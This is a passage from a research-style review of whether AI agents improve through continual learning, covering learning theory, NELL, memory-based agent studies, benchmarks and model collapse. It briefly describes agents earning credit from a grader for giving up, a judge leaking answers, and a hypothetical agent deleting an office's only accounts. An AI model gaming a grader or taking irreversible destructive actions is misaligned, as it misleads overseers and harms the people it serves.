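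Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab, made a similar point in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (August 2026). Sutton said that programs can plan in games and mathematics because programmers know what each move does, but that the field had no example of a system that learned a model of its world and then planned with it. This seems too strong. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of EfficientZero, which practises Atari games inside a model it has learned. He writes that after two hours of real play it would probably beat a human novice who had played for the same time. The example is limited, though, because an Atari game, like chess, starts again after every loss. Javed made a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that no system plans with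 abstractions it has discovered for itself.

### What learning theory guarantees

One result in learning theory comes close to a proof that a single learner could succeed anywhere. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that considers every program that could have produced the data so far. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, which drew on it, his method halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. As new data arrive, the predictor discards the programs that got them wrong and takes a weighted vote of the rest. Suppose that the data are a string of ones and zeros from some source $\mu$ whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Solomonoff proved that

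$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[(m_t-\mu_t)^2\big]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

where $m_t$ is the predictor's probability that the next digit is a one, $\mu_t$ is the true probability, and $K(\mu)$ has the same meaning as in Legg and Hutter's formula. The sum runs over all future time and is still finite, so the errors must die away. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most 347. The predictor should therefore be wrong by more than 0.1 no more than about 34,700 times, even if it makes predictions forever.

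No computer can run this method, called Solomonoff induction. To find all the programs that fit the data, a computer would have to know which programs will ever produce their next digit, and Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can answer such questions. A real program can only approximate the method by running short programs for a limited time. Some researchers think that large language models do something similar, but the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to an approximation.

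Real computers can run Hedge, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s. Suppose the ticket agent has $N$ rules for choosing tickets, which learning theorists would call experts, and gives them equal weight at first. For each booking, it picks a rule at random in proportion to the weights. Afterwards it cuts the weight of every rule that would have chosen badly. If the size of the cut is right, then over $T$ bookings the agent's expected number of errors exceeds that of the best single rule by at most

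$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\ln N}$$

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 bookings, this is about 186 errors, or at most about 0.019 per booking. The agent must cut a rule's weight by about 7% each time. The bound holds for any clients, even if they chose their trips in advance to make the agent fail.

But the guarantee only compares the agent with the best rule on the list. If that rule is wrong 40% of the time, Hedge guarantees only that the agent will be wrong no more than about 42% of the time. A longer list weakens the guarantee only slightly, since a million rules would raise the excess to just 2.6 percentage points. Hedge doesn't create new rules, however, so someone still has to put a good one on the list.

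Hedge also needs to know, after every booking, how all 1,000 rules would have done. The ticket agent sees only what happened with the ticket it bought. For Exp3, a standard algorithm for this harder problem, the corresponding bound is $\sqrt{2TN\ln N}$. With the same numbers, the bound is about 11,750 extra errors in 10,000 bookings, so it guarantees nothing. The agent would need 40 million bookings to bring the bound back down to 0.019 per booking.

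This arithmetic helps explain why Patel thinks replay matters so much. Developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a piece of software, have each try to add the same feature, and compare the results. He calls such tasks "grindable" and argues that this is one reason AI has improved faster at coding than at using ordinary websites. Amazon would soon block a thousand agents that repeated the same checkout. Developers can build imitation websites for practice, and Patel expects models to take over building them. But nobody can rerun an election or a court case to find out which decision determined the outcome.

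Even an agent that improves with every update may stop short of its target. Suppose its success rate after $n$ updates is

$$0.5+0.4\,(1-2^{-n})$$

The agent's success rate starts at 50%, then reaches 70%, 80% and 85%. After ten updates it is 89.96%, and it will keep improving without ever reaching 90%. If a good human assistant succeeds 95% of the time, the agent will never match them. A ceiling like this could come from anything the updates don't change, such as the rule for measuring nearness in Chollet's table of stored situations. Humans show that no ceiling below human level applies to every possible learner, but one may still apply to a language model with frozen weights and a file of notes.

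### Mistakes an agent can't take back

Hedge compares the agent with its best rule on the bookings that actually came up, so it doesn't count the business lost when an angry client leaves for good. Mistakes that can't be undone are a problem for learning agents in general. Marcus Hutter, the co-author of the intelligence formula, gives the example of two worlds that look the same at first. In one, going left leads to permanent reward and going right to permanent misery, and in the other it is the reverse. No agent without prior information can do well in both, because it finds out which world it is in only after making an irreversible choice.

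An agent that grows steadily more careful may still be almost certain to make an irreversible mistake eventually. Suppose that on task $t$ the agent has a $1/(100+t)$ chance of making one, such as deleting the office's only copy of its accounts. The risk falls from about 1% on the first task to 0.1% on the 900th. The chance of having avoided such a mistake through $n$ tasks is $100/(100+n)$, which is 10% after 900 tasks and 1% after 9,900. The agent has a chance of avoiding one indefinitely only if its risk falls fast enough that the sum of the risks over all future tasks is finite.

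People learn about some dangers by being warned. A child doesn't have to fall off a roof to learn that falling is dangerous, and an agent that has read a great deal of human writing starts with many such warnings. Copies of an agent can also learn from a disaster that befalls one of them, as long as the others survive it. Neither helps much with a danger that nobody has met before. Patel describes learning in changing environments that can't be reset as a known open problem in reinforcement learning.

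### Does the learning have to continue after release?

Some researchers expect AI systems to reach general intelligence while doing most of their learning before release. Patel calls this the AI companies' big bet. The companies train a model on millions of tasks with checkable results, hoping it will acquire general problem-solving skills, and then rely on its context for what it needs to know about a particular job. Patel estimates that models in training learn a millionth as much from each example as people do. The companies answer that they pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

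Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defended this approach to Patel in February 2026. He said that training and in-context learning "may just be enough" to produce his "country of geniuses in a data centre", though there might be gaps. A million tokens of context can hold what would take a person days or weeks to read. A new programmer may need six months to learn a company's code, while a model reads it before starting work. Patel replied that code is unusual because so much of what a programmer needs to know is already written down. Amodei regarded longer contexts as an engineering problem and thought there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, expects developers to get something indistinguishable from human learning just by continuing to scale up.

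Patel (2025) had doubted this after spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. A model would learn his preferences partway through a session and start making good suggestions, then lose those preferences when the session ended. He compared relying on written notes to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once and giving the next one written instructions, which could never enable a beginner to play Charlie Parker. He thought there was an even chance that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he still held that notes between sessions would not be enough for whole jobs.

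The saxophone is a persuasive example because so much of playing it can't be put into words. But a note works well for something like a hotel's date format, which is easy to write down. How much notes can help an agent therefore depends on how much of its job can be put into words, which neither Patel nor Amodei has measured.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's 2025 essay, thought the gap between human and AI learning was one of degree. He suggested that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same. Current systems are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. He also argued that the problem can't be too easy, because if a machine could learn as much as a person from the same experience and computation, developers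 would already have enough computing power for vastly superhuman AI. A human brain performs perhaps $3\times10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime, and the largest training runs would soon use $10^{27}$, over 3,000 times as many.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that humans don't fit the usual idea of AGI, because a person lacks most of the knowledge that the world's jobs require and learns what each job needs. He therefore imagines releasing something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old" that could learn to be a doctor or a programmer. He expects current methods to keep improving for a while and then "peter out", because models don't generalise as reliably as people do. If he is right, more experience alone won't make models generalise as well as people.

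Sutton and Javed went further in the Sequoia Capital interview. They argued that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's knowledge will be a rough approximation, suited at best to the part of the world it has encountered. When it moves to another part, it has to learn again. Javed gave the example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk by watching their feet.

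Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His OaK design, outlined in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), replaces the single step size $\eta$ of ordinary training with a separate one for each weight, which the system learns to set. Most weights would then barely change when the system learned from a new example, so the knowledge in them would survive. He would combine this with continual backpropagation, which supplies fresh units for new learning. But Javed said developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use these methods, and he and Sutton have yet to show that the methods work at the scale of today's language models. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer in early 2026 that a system with human-level learning would also have to collect its own training data and work out for itself what problem it was solving.

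Javed does not expect any one system to learn everything. He pointed out that two equally large systems could not fully model each other, so there would always be something left to learn. He and Sutton expect many minds that share a design but have different experiences. Patel expects the copies of a model to pool what they learn, so that one model could in effect learn every job in the economy. Such a model would meet the strongest form of the generality claim. A system like Sutskever's student would meet the claim only in the sense that it could learn any job a person could.

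Pooling works now only where millions of people want the same thing. Patel's example is the code editor Cursor, whose autocomplete model handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions programmers accept. One office produces far too little data for that kind of training. The agent also cannot keep everything in its context, because memory would fill up quickly. Patel calculates that one open model, Llama 3 70B, stores about 35 million times as much information per token in its context as it retains in its weights per token of training.

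Patel thinks a technique called on-policy self-distillation might connect the two. After a week of work, the model with the whole week in its context acts as teacher. The original model attempts the same kind of work without that context, and training makes its token-by-token predictions more like the teacher's. This needs no separate reward for each task, but the model will learn the teacher's misunderstandings along with its insights. He imagines that the user would guard against this by giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end of the week. That is one bit of feedback, and a user who gave a thumbs-up because the trips went well might also be approving a wrong date format that hadn't caused trouble yet.

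## Do agents that learn from their own successes and failures become more generally capable?

In January 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started NELL (Never-Ending Language Learner), a program that read web pages around the clock and added what it found to its own knowledge base. It ran for years, far longer than any of the agents that researchers tested in 2026.

*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes NELL's design. The researchers gave NELL 123 categories, such as cities and companies, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport. They also gave it 10 to 15 examples of each and 500 million web pages to read. One component learned which phrases, such as "mayor of", tend to appear next to the names of known cities, and used them to find more cities. Other components searched lists and tables,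 analyzed how names were spelled, and inferred new facts from old ones. NELL accepted a candidate fact if one component assigned it very high confidence or if several components proposed it. It then retrained its components on the enlarged knowledge base and repeated the process.

The weakness of this loop is that NELL also trains on its false beliefs. After 67 days it had 242,453 beliefs, and Carlson and colleagues estimated that 74% were true. Estimated accuracy fell from 90% for beliefs added in the first third of the run to 71% in the second and 57% in the last. The New York Times described how one error led to another in *Aiming to Learn as We Do, a Machine Teaches Itself* (2010). NELL had a good list of baked goods until it added "Internet cookies". It then processed text about people deleting their cookies and files, and classified files as baked goods too.

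From June 2010, the researchers spent about five minutes on each category and relation every two weeks, correcting the obvious errors. By October, NELL had 390,000 beliefs, with an estimated accuracy of 87%. This is what one would expect if a little outside correction stops errors from leading to more errors, but nobody ran a second NELL without corrections for comparison.

By 2018 NELL's knowledge base held 120 million beliefs, most of them with low confidence, according to Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues in *Never-Ending Learning* (2018). They also had versions of NELL from different dates read the same text, and the later versions read it more accurately, so NELL had improved at reading as well as storing more. But people were still correcting it, and some parts of it never changed, such as its method for picking out noun phrases, which no amount of reading could improve. After eight years,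 NELL was much better at filling in categories and relations, but that was still essentially all it did.

### Repairing failures without learning from them

NELL seldom received any sign that a belief was wrong. An agent that acts in the world gets such signs all the time, as when a booking form rejects a date. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent can learn from failures alone. For each of ten language models, they collected tasks that the model had failed three times in a row. An agent with frozen weights then worked through these tasks, starting with an empty knowledge base that it updated only after a failure. It saw ordinary error messages, but nobody told it whether it had failed or why.

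The study tested three kinds of knowledge base: ReasoningBank's written lessons, a skills document maintained by the SkillOpt system, and guidance that the Evo-Harness system builds into the program around the model. The tasks were household chores in ALFWorld, simulated customer service, tasks on WebArena's websites, and tasks in an online shop.

After each update, the agent retried the task it had just failed. On the WebArena sites, between 3.5% and 15.4% of these retries succeeded. Some of those successes were probably luck. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of completing a task will fail four times in a row about two-thirds of the time, and may then succeed on the fifth attempt without having learned anything.

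The agents did worse on held-out tasks, where most finished at or below their starting scores. On WebArena's discussion forum, a small model called Qwen3.5-4B went from solving 7 of 27 held-out tasks to 2. A larger model in the same family repaired 11% of its failures there, but its held-out score fell from 15 to 13. In the online shop, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, fell from 31.1 to 23.8 points out of 100. When Zhao and colleagues extended the household chores to 800 tasks, the agents still showed no sustained improvement on held-out ones.

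Among the exceptions, Qwen3.5-27B rose from 21.6 to 32.2 points in the online shop with SkillOpt, which adopts a change only if it raises the score on a separate set of validation tasks. The agent never sees that score, but it is still an external check and may be why SkillOpt's results varied less than those of the other two systems.

Three hired annotators then traced how the agents had turned particular failures into lessons, looking for four types of error. In a false success, the agent praises something that helped cause the failure. In a misattribution, it blames the wrong cause. In the third type, it distorts a sound observation, for instance by turning "go back before a new search" into "always go back from a results page". In the fourth, it gives advice that will cause new failures, such as telling a customer-service agent to give up after three explanations when repairs are still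 available. The table gives the percentage of updates that contained each error, and one update could contain several.

| Tasks | Model | Knowledge base | False success | Misattribution | Distortion | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | Qwen3.5-27B | Written lessons | 41.3 | 46.5 | 32.6 | 35.5 |
| Household chores | Qwen3.5-27B | Skills | 43.8 | 39.7 | 28.8 | 37.0 |
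| Household chores | Qwen3.5-27B | Harness | 29.9 | 38.6 | 31.5 | 36.2 |
| Household chores | GPT-5.6 Sol | Harness | 21.2 | 31.0 | 25.7 | 23.9 |
| Customer service | Qwen3.5-27B | Written lessons | 34.0 | 53.2 | 29.8 | 42.6 |
| Customer service | Qwen3.5-27B | Skills | 37.8 | 48.6 | 35.1 | 43.2 |
| Customer service | Qwen3.5-27B | Harness | 27.9 | 44.2 | 34.9 | 32.6 |
| Customer service | GPT-5.6 Sol | Harness | 31.7 | 39.0 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
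| Online shop | Qwen3.5-27B | Skills | 43.3 | 31.3 | 23.9 | 38.8 |
| Online shop | Qwen3.5-27B | Harness | 28.2 | 32.4 | 23.9 | 36.6 |
| Online shop | GPT-5.6 Sol | Harness | 19.7 | 24.6 | 26.2 | 23.0 |

In one household task, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent its first 20 steps checking ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there, and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. It then stored a lesson to search every container of one type before trying another. In the lesson, the agent credited this method with finding the statue, although the method had used up most of its time.

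True lessons may not be enough to make agents generalise. Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had verified. In all five combinations of model and environment they tried, the agents then fixed slightly more of their old failures. But in four of the five, the final held-out score was no better than with no lessons. The verified lessons were mostly about particular steps in particular tasks.

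Using Qwen3.5-27B, Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of relaxing the rules: showing the agent the official verdict on each attempt, letting it investigate a failure for ten more turns, and letting it learn from successes. All three tended to improve held-out scores, but learning from successes helped by far the most. A successful booking shows the agent a way to complete the whole form, while a failed one only rules out one way of filling it in.

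This comparison is somewhat unfair to learning from failure, however, because the successes came from tasks that the model had solved three times out of three, and the failures came from tasks it had never solved. The agents that learned from successes were therefore also learning from easier tasks, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) reports better results for learning from failure. An agent running on GPT-5.5 handled requests that each required several software tools, which it first had to find with a search function. It handled 200 requests for each of four imaginary users and updated its lessons after every 20, so it was always tested on requests it hadn't yet learned from. Without a memory, it answered 68.1% of requests correctly. Lessons from failures raised this to 71.0%, lessons from successes to 72.2%, and both together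 to 73.2%. The differences between the three kinds of memory were too small to rule out chance, but the agent did better with each of them than with no memory.

Lessons from failures and lessons from successes also helped in different ways. The agent found 81.0% of the tools it needed with lessons from failures, 78.7% with lessons from successes, and 75.2% with no memory. Lessons from successes made its tool calls more accurate and let it finish in fewer turns.

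The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the tool study, a "failure" could be one bad step within a successful attempt, and the agent received an error message whenever it called a tool wrongly. This makes it far easier to work out which step went wrong than when the only feedback is that 30 steps ended without the statue under the lamp.

### Do agents use what they write down?

An agent may not act on a lesson even when the lesson is true and general. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested this by tampering with agents' memories just before they started a task. They distinguished raw experience (full records of past attempts) from condensed experience (the lessons drawn from those attempts). If an agent relies on a lesson, scrambling it should change how well the agent does.

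Agents usually performed much worse when their raw records were replaced with records from unrelated tasks, or when only the heading that introduced the records was left. But replacing the condensed lessons with irrelevant advice, or even with strings of symbols such as "%$#&", often made almost no difference. The pattern held for both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across six sizes of the open model Qwen3, the larger models performed better but made no more use of the lessons.

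ReasoningBank stores no raw records that could drown out its lessons. When Zhao and colleagues removed those lessons altogether, success fell on all four WebArena sites they tried, but replacing the lessons with nonsense barely lowered it. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a block of text in that position, whatever the text says. This casts doubt on earlier results in which an agent with a memory beat one without, because such a result doesn't show that the agent learned from its experience unless the experimenters also tried a memory full of nonsense.

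Zhao and colleagues suggest three causes: many lessons are too vague to change what an agent does, models tend to favour their immediate context over retrieved text, and on some tasks, especially factual questions, the model already knows enough from training. If vagueness is a large part of the problem, more specific lessons should help.

### When lessons pile up

*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to produce better lessons and keep them organized. The system attempts each task eight times before writing a lesson. A judging model looks for attempts that failed, or that succeeded for the wrong reasons. The system compares these with the sound successes and drafts a lesson, including when it applies. It then checks the draft against similar lessons in memory, discards duplicates, and replaces old advice that the new lesson corrects.

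Song and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a sequence of 450 software tasks to see how its performance changed as its memory grew. At intervals they tested it on the first 50 tasks and on 50 it had never seen. Two older memory systems, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, helped at first. But as they added more lessons, performance declined and eventually fell below that of the same model with no memory. This happened sooner on the unseen tasks. After 400 tasks, ReasoningBank held 665 lessons and Hippo held 83. With Hippo, the model solved 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the unseen ones, at least 22 percentage points more than with either older system. With a version of Hippo that only added lessons and never deleted any, it solved 72% and 66%.

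On WebArena, Hippo raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 64.2% without memory to 72.9%, while ReasoningBank raised it to only 64.4%. Another version of Hippo, which let the model freely rewrite and merge its old lessons, lowered the rate to 54.6%. This drop is consistent with the collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw when a model condensed its own notes, and suggests that adding and deleting whole entries is safer than rewriting them.

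The eight attempts per task complicate these results. Song and colleagues averaged the score over all eight, so Hippo didn't get full credit for a task it solved only once. But an agent with no memory also benefits from extra attempts. On four of the WebArena sites, it solved 64.3% of tasks with a single attempt and 73.6% at least once in eight attempts. Hippo's average for a single attempt on the same four sites works out at 71.8%. If something can recognise a correct answer, trying again does about as well as learning, at least on the task in hand. Song and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and propose that anyone who claims an agent has improved itself should have to show that it beats plain retries.

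A second complication is that on WebArena the judge could see the correct answers. The system that wrote the lessons could not, but the judge's comments sometimes gave it a strong hint. One task asked how much a customer had spent on home decoration on a certain day. Without a memory, the agent answered $260.69 in all eight attempts. With Hippo, it answered $265.69, the official answer, in all eight. The extra $5 was a share of the shipping charge. The agent had picked up the shipping rule from an earlier task about food, after the judge compared its wrong totals with the right one. This is real learning, and it shows that an agent will follow a lesson that is specific enough, but much of what the agent learned was how WebArena counts shipping.

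Many of the tasks were also similar, and in 363 of 752 recorded cases Hippo already had a lesson from another version of the same task, with a different product or date. The results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, are more persuasive because the judge had no access to the answers or the official verdicts. Hippo raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score there from 81.5% to 88.5%.

An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from an external check. In one set of runs, WebArena's grader accepted 7,937 attempts. The judge flagged 412 of them as lucky, and 345 of those contained no answer. For some questions, the right response is that nothing matches, and the grader gave an agent that had given up the same credit as one that had searched and found nothing. When Song and colleagues replaced the judge with the official verdicts, the success rate fell by 1.8 to 8.5 percentage points, depending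 on the site.

### How much does experience add?

An agent can score well on a test because it learned during the test or because it was good to begin with. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running every agent twice. In the stateful run, it keeps its experience from one problem to the next. In the stateless run, it meets every problem afresh. The difference between the scores is the gain, which they divide by the room there was for improvement:

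$$\hat g=\frac{\bar r_{\text{stateful}}-\bar r_{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{stateless}}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward per problem and $r_{\max}$ is the highest average possible. If the maximum is 1 and an agent scores 0.40 when it starts afresh and 0.55 when it keeps its experience, its gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The gain is negative if keeping its experience lowers the agent's score.

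The benchmark covers six kinds of work, each with hidden regularities that an agent can discover only by doing the work. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately cryptic names, and scores more for using fewer queries. An agent that learns early that one column stores prices in cents doesn't have to work it out again. Halfway through, the database's structure changes, making some of what the agent has learned false.

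The largest gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which kept the whole history of its work in its context instead of using a memory system. The table compares this approach with other ways of storing experience for the three models that Asawa and colleagues tested with more than one method.

| Model | Whole history in context | Notepad kept by the model | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Claude Code 23.9% |
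| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | Mem0 20.2%, Codex 14.6%, ACE 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory, and it did in most of these comparisons. But Mem0, which extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, did as well as plain context with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did better than plain context with Gemini. The margins of error are also several points wide. Plain context most clearly beat ACE, the system of itemised notes with counters, which cost more than three times as much to run with the same model and gained less than half as much.

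Plain context keeps all of the agent's original observations, while a note records how the agent interpreted them at the time. If the agent guessed wrong about a column, or the database has since changed, the note stays wrong, and Asawa and colleagues found that agents often kept their early beliefs despite feedback. An agent that still has the original observations can later draw a different conclusion from them. Agents' tendency to use raw records and ignore condensed lessons would also give plain context an advantage.

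The test conditions also favoured plain context, because each sequence had only tens of problems and most of the history fitted in the context window. Several years of office work would not fit. Even so, GPT-5.4 with its whole history in context gained almost nothing on the first problem after the environment changed. Nearly all of its gain came from repeated exposure to one version of a task. In three of the six kinds of work, including poker and work on an unfamiliar body of code, even the best system gained very little. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

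The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same role. In one task, an engineer reviews fixes to a processor design, diagnoses a bug in it, adapts a fix, checks the security of the result, and writes a notice for customers. The agent has to pass each assignment to unlock the next, and later assignments draw on earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the 600 assignments when it could submit once. When it could see which part of a failed submission was deficient and try again, it passed 47.7%. It completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks.

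The 47.7% score measures learning and existing skill together. An agent that learned nothing and passed 76% of the assignments it reached would clear about 47% of the levels, because failing an assignment also means missing the levels above it. The exam's main results include no run in which the agent's memory is wiped between tasks, so they don't measure gain in Asawa and colleagues' sense. According to the exam's paper, such a comparison would be needed to find out what the retained knowledge contributes. The score rose from 42.2% to 47.7% when the agent was allowed a second attempt, but some of that improvement would probably have come from trying again without any feedback.

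Scores on the exam depended heavily on the harness. With feedback, the same six models, with identical weights, cleared an average of 28.2% of levels in the open harness Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw, another open harness.

### A much larger rise on ARC-AGI-3

While these memory systems were adding a few percentage points, AI scores on ARC-AGI-3, another test of learning, rose from under 1% to over 60%. The test consists of small interactive games with no instructions. Players have to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it, and they score higher for using fewer actions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every game, while the best AI model at the launch in March, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. In September, the foundation reported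 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% on the harness it uses to compare models.

None of these models changed its weights during the test. Within a game, a model learns from its own successes and failures, but only in its context. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% came from developers training new models, not from any agent's accumulated notes. By Chollet's standard of efficiency in acquiring new skills, this rise matters much more than a better memory for WebArena's websites.

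A supporter of the generality claim could answer that training is itself learning from success and failure, so if practice on checkable tasks produces a model that can learn unfamiliar games, experience has made the model more general. This is probably the best evidence for the claim so far. But people chose the tasks, built the checks and decided when to train again. Developers also publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much of the rise came from this kind of practice, from larger models or better data, or from practice on games like those in the test.

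The harness matters here too. On the same day that Astra scored 62.7%, it scored 99.9% with the same weights on a second harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. The 37-point difference came from how the system handled a game's history while playing, and it is larger than any improvement from a memory system in the studies above. So a low score for an agent with frozen weights may reflect its harness more than what the model can learn.

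### What tests with frozen weights leave open

The evidence is good enough to say that an agent can get better at its job without any change to its weights, if it sees some successes and something removes its bad lessons. It is also good enough to say that this doesn't happen by default. An agent that accumulates its own conclusions unchecked may well end up worse than it started.

These experiments provide little evidence that agents become more generally capable. Most could not have provided much, because they tested agents on new tasks from the same websites, households or shops as the practice tasks. Nobody has shown, for example, that experience booking travel makes an agent better at accounting. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* comes closest to a wider test. In it, lessons learned while serving one imaginary user remained useful for another with different interests, but lessons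 such as searching for one tool at a time would help with almost any request for several tools.

The failures do not refute the generality claim either, because the weights were frozen in every one of the 2026 memory experiments. The agent could change the text the model was given, but not how the model processed it. If a model tends to ignore abstract advice on the first task, it will still tend to do so on the eight-hundredth, however good the advice has become. A plateau in such an experiment may therefore not show what the same experience could do if it were used to update the weights. Frozen weights also make agents look more reliable than they might otherwise be, because they prevent catastrophic forgetting, which could turn out to be the main drawback of a more powerful way of learning.

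A direct test would give two copies of one model the same months of work. Both would keep notes, but one would also update its weights from its own results, without anyone choosing what it learned from. Both would then attempt a different kind of job, alongside a third copy with no experience. NELL is still the closest precedent because it retrained its own components as it worked. Its accuracy was falling before people began correcting it.

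## Can statistical optimisation produce knowledge that was not in its data?

A common view is that an agent that retrained its own weights would still only be doing statistics. Training makes a model give higher probability to the text or actions in its data. The model can then combine parts of that data in new ways, but according to this objection it can't produce knowledge that the data didn't already contain, so an agent that learned from its own output would keep rearranging the same knowledge however long it ran.

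An episode from October 2025 seems to fit this view. An OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the problems, had listed them as open because he personally knew of no solution.

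Information theory also has a theorem that seems to support the objection, the data-processing inequality. Let $M$ be some unknown fact about the world, $D$ everything a system has to work with, and $Y$ whatever the system produces from $D$. Then

$$I(M;Y)\le I(M;D)$$

where $I(M;Y)$ is the average number of bits that $Y$ reveals about $M$. The ticket agent could reread its old bookings for a century without finding out whether a client it has never dealt with gets seasick. But neither could a person.

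The theorem rules out less than it seems to, as Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, explain with a simple example. A list has $n$ positions, and exactly one of them contains a mark. The whole list settles where the mark is, but a learner that has time to inspect only $b$ positions gets, on average,

$$\log_2 n-\frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

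bits about it. With 1,024 positions, inspecting half of them yields 5.5 bits, and inspecting all of them yields the full 10. The list never changed. In the same way, a large number already determines its own factors, though finding them may take years. A system can therefore discover things that its data implied but nobody had worked out. Computation alone can't reveal what the data left open.

Zenil and colleagues also tested this, using 48 hidden rules for generating strings of ones and zeros. They gave several predictors the first 16 digits of each string and had them predict the next 64. A small neural network trained on the 16 digits got 54.4% right, barely better than guessing. A program that averaged the predictions of every candidate rule consistent with those digits got 74.8%. The comparison favours the program, which started with 11,250 candidate rules that included the right one.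 But the program's accuracy rose as the researchers let it consider longer rules with the same 16 digits, which shows that more computation can improve predictions from fixed data.

### A model trained on its own output

The objection is much stronger against a system that learns only from what it has itself produced. Suppose a model gives each possible text $x$ the probability $Q(x)$, and its developers train a successor, $R$, on text that the model writes. With unlimited text, the successor's average loss is

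$$H(Q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R)$$

The first term, the entropy of $Q$, doesn't depend on the successor. The second measures how far $R$ differs from $Q$, and is zero when $R=Q$ and positive otherwise. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. Zenil and colleagues conclude that a model can't improve by imitating itself, so any improvement must come from somewhere else, such as a filter that keeps only the good text.

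A successor trained on a limited amount of a model's text can lose some of what the model had learned. Suppose that 1% of an office's bookings need a wheelchair space, and that a model has learned this perfectly. It writes 100 imaginary bookings to train its successor. The chance that none of them includes a wheelchair space is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If none does, a successor that learns the exact frequencies in the sample will give wheelchair spaces a probability of zero, and no later model trained only on its output can get them back.

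In other samples the share rises to 2% or 3%, so the average over many runs remains 1%. But a share that reaches zero stays there. If the process continues long enough, about 99 runs in 100 will end with no bookings that need a wheelchair space, and in the other run every booking will need one. Biologists call this process genetic drift. Zenil and colleagues measure variety by the chance that two randomly chosen bookings differ, which falls on average by a factor of $1-1/N$ in each generation, where $N$ is the number of samples. With 100 samples, half of the variety is lost after about 69 generations.

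When each model in a chain is trained on the previous model's output, rare items usually disappear first. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found that the number of generations before a word disappears grows about linearly with how often it occurred in the original text. When the models fit a bell curve instead, its spread shrinks to roughly zero after as many generations as there are samples in each generation.

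Researchers call this kind of deterioration model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it as a decline in performance as developers train each new generation of models on more AI-generated data. Real neural networks don't simply copy frequencies, and they usually give some probability to things they have never seen. But Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that training indiscriminately on generated data makes the rare parts of the original distribution disappear, as *Technohybridism* (2026) recounts.

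### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), found that collapse no longer occurred when developers added the generated data to the real data instead of replacing the real data. The reason is easiest to see when the model has only one number to learn, such as the average price of a ticket.

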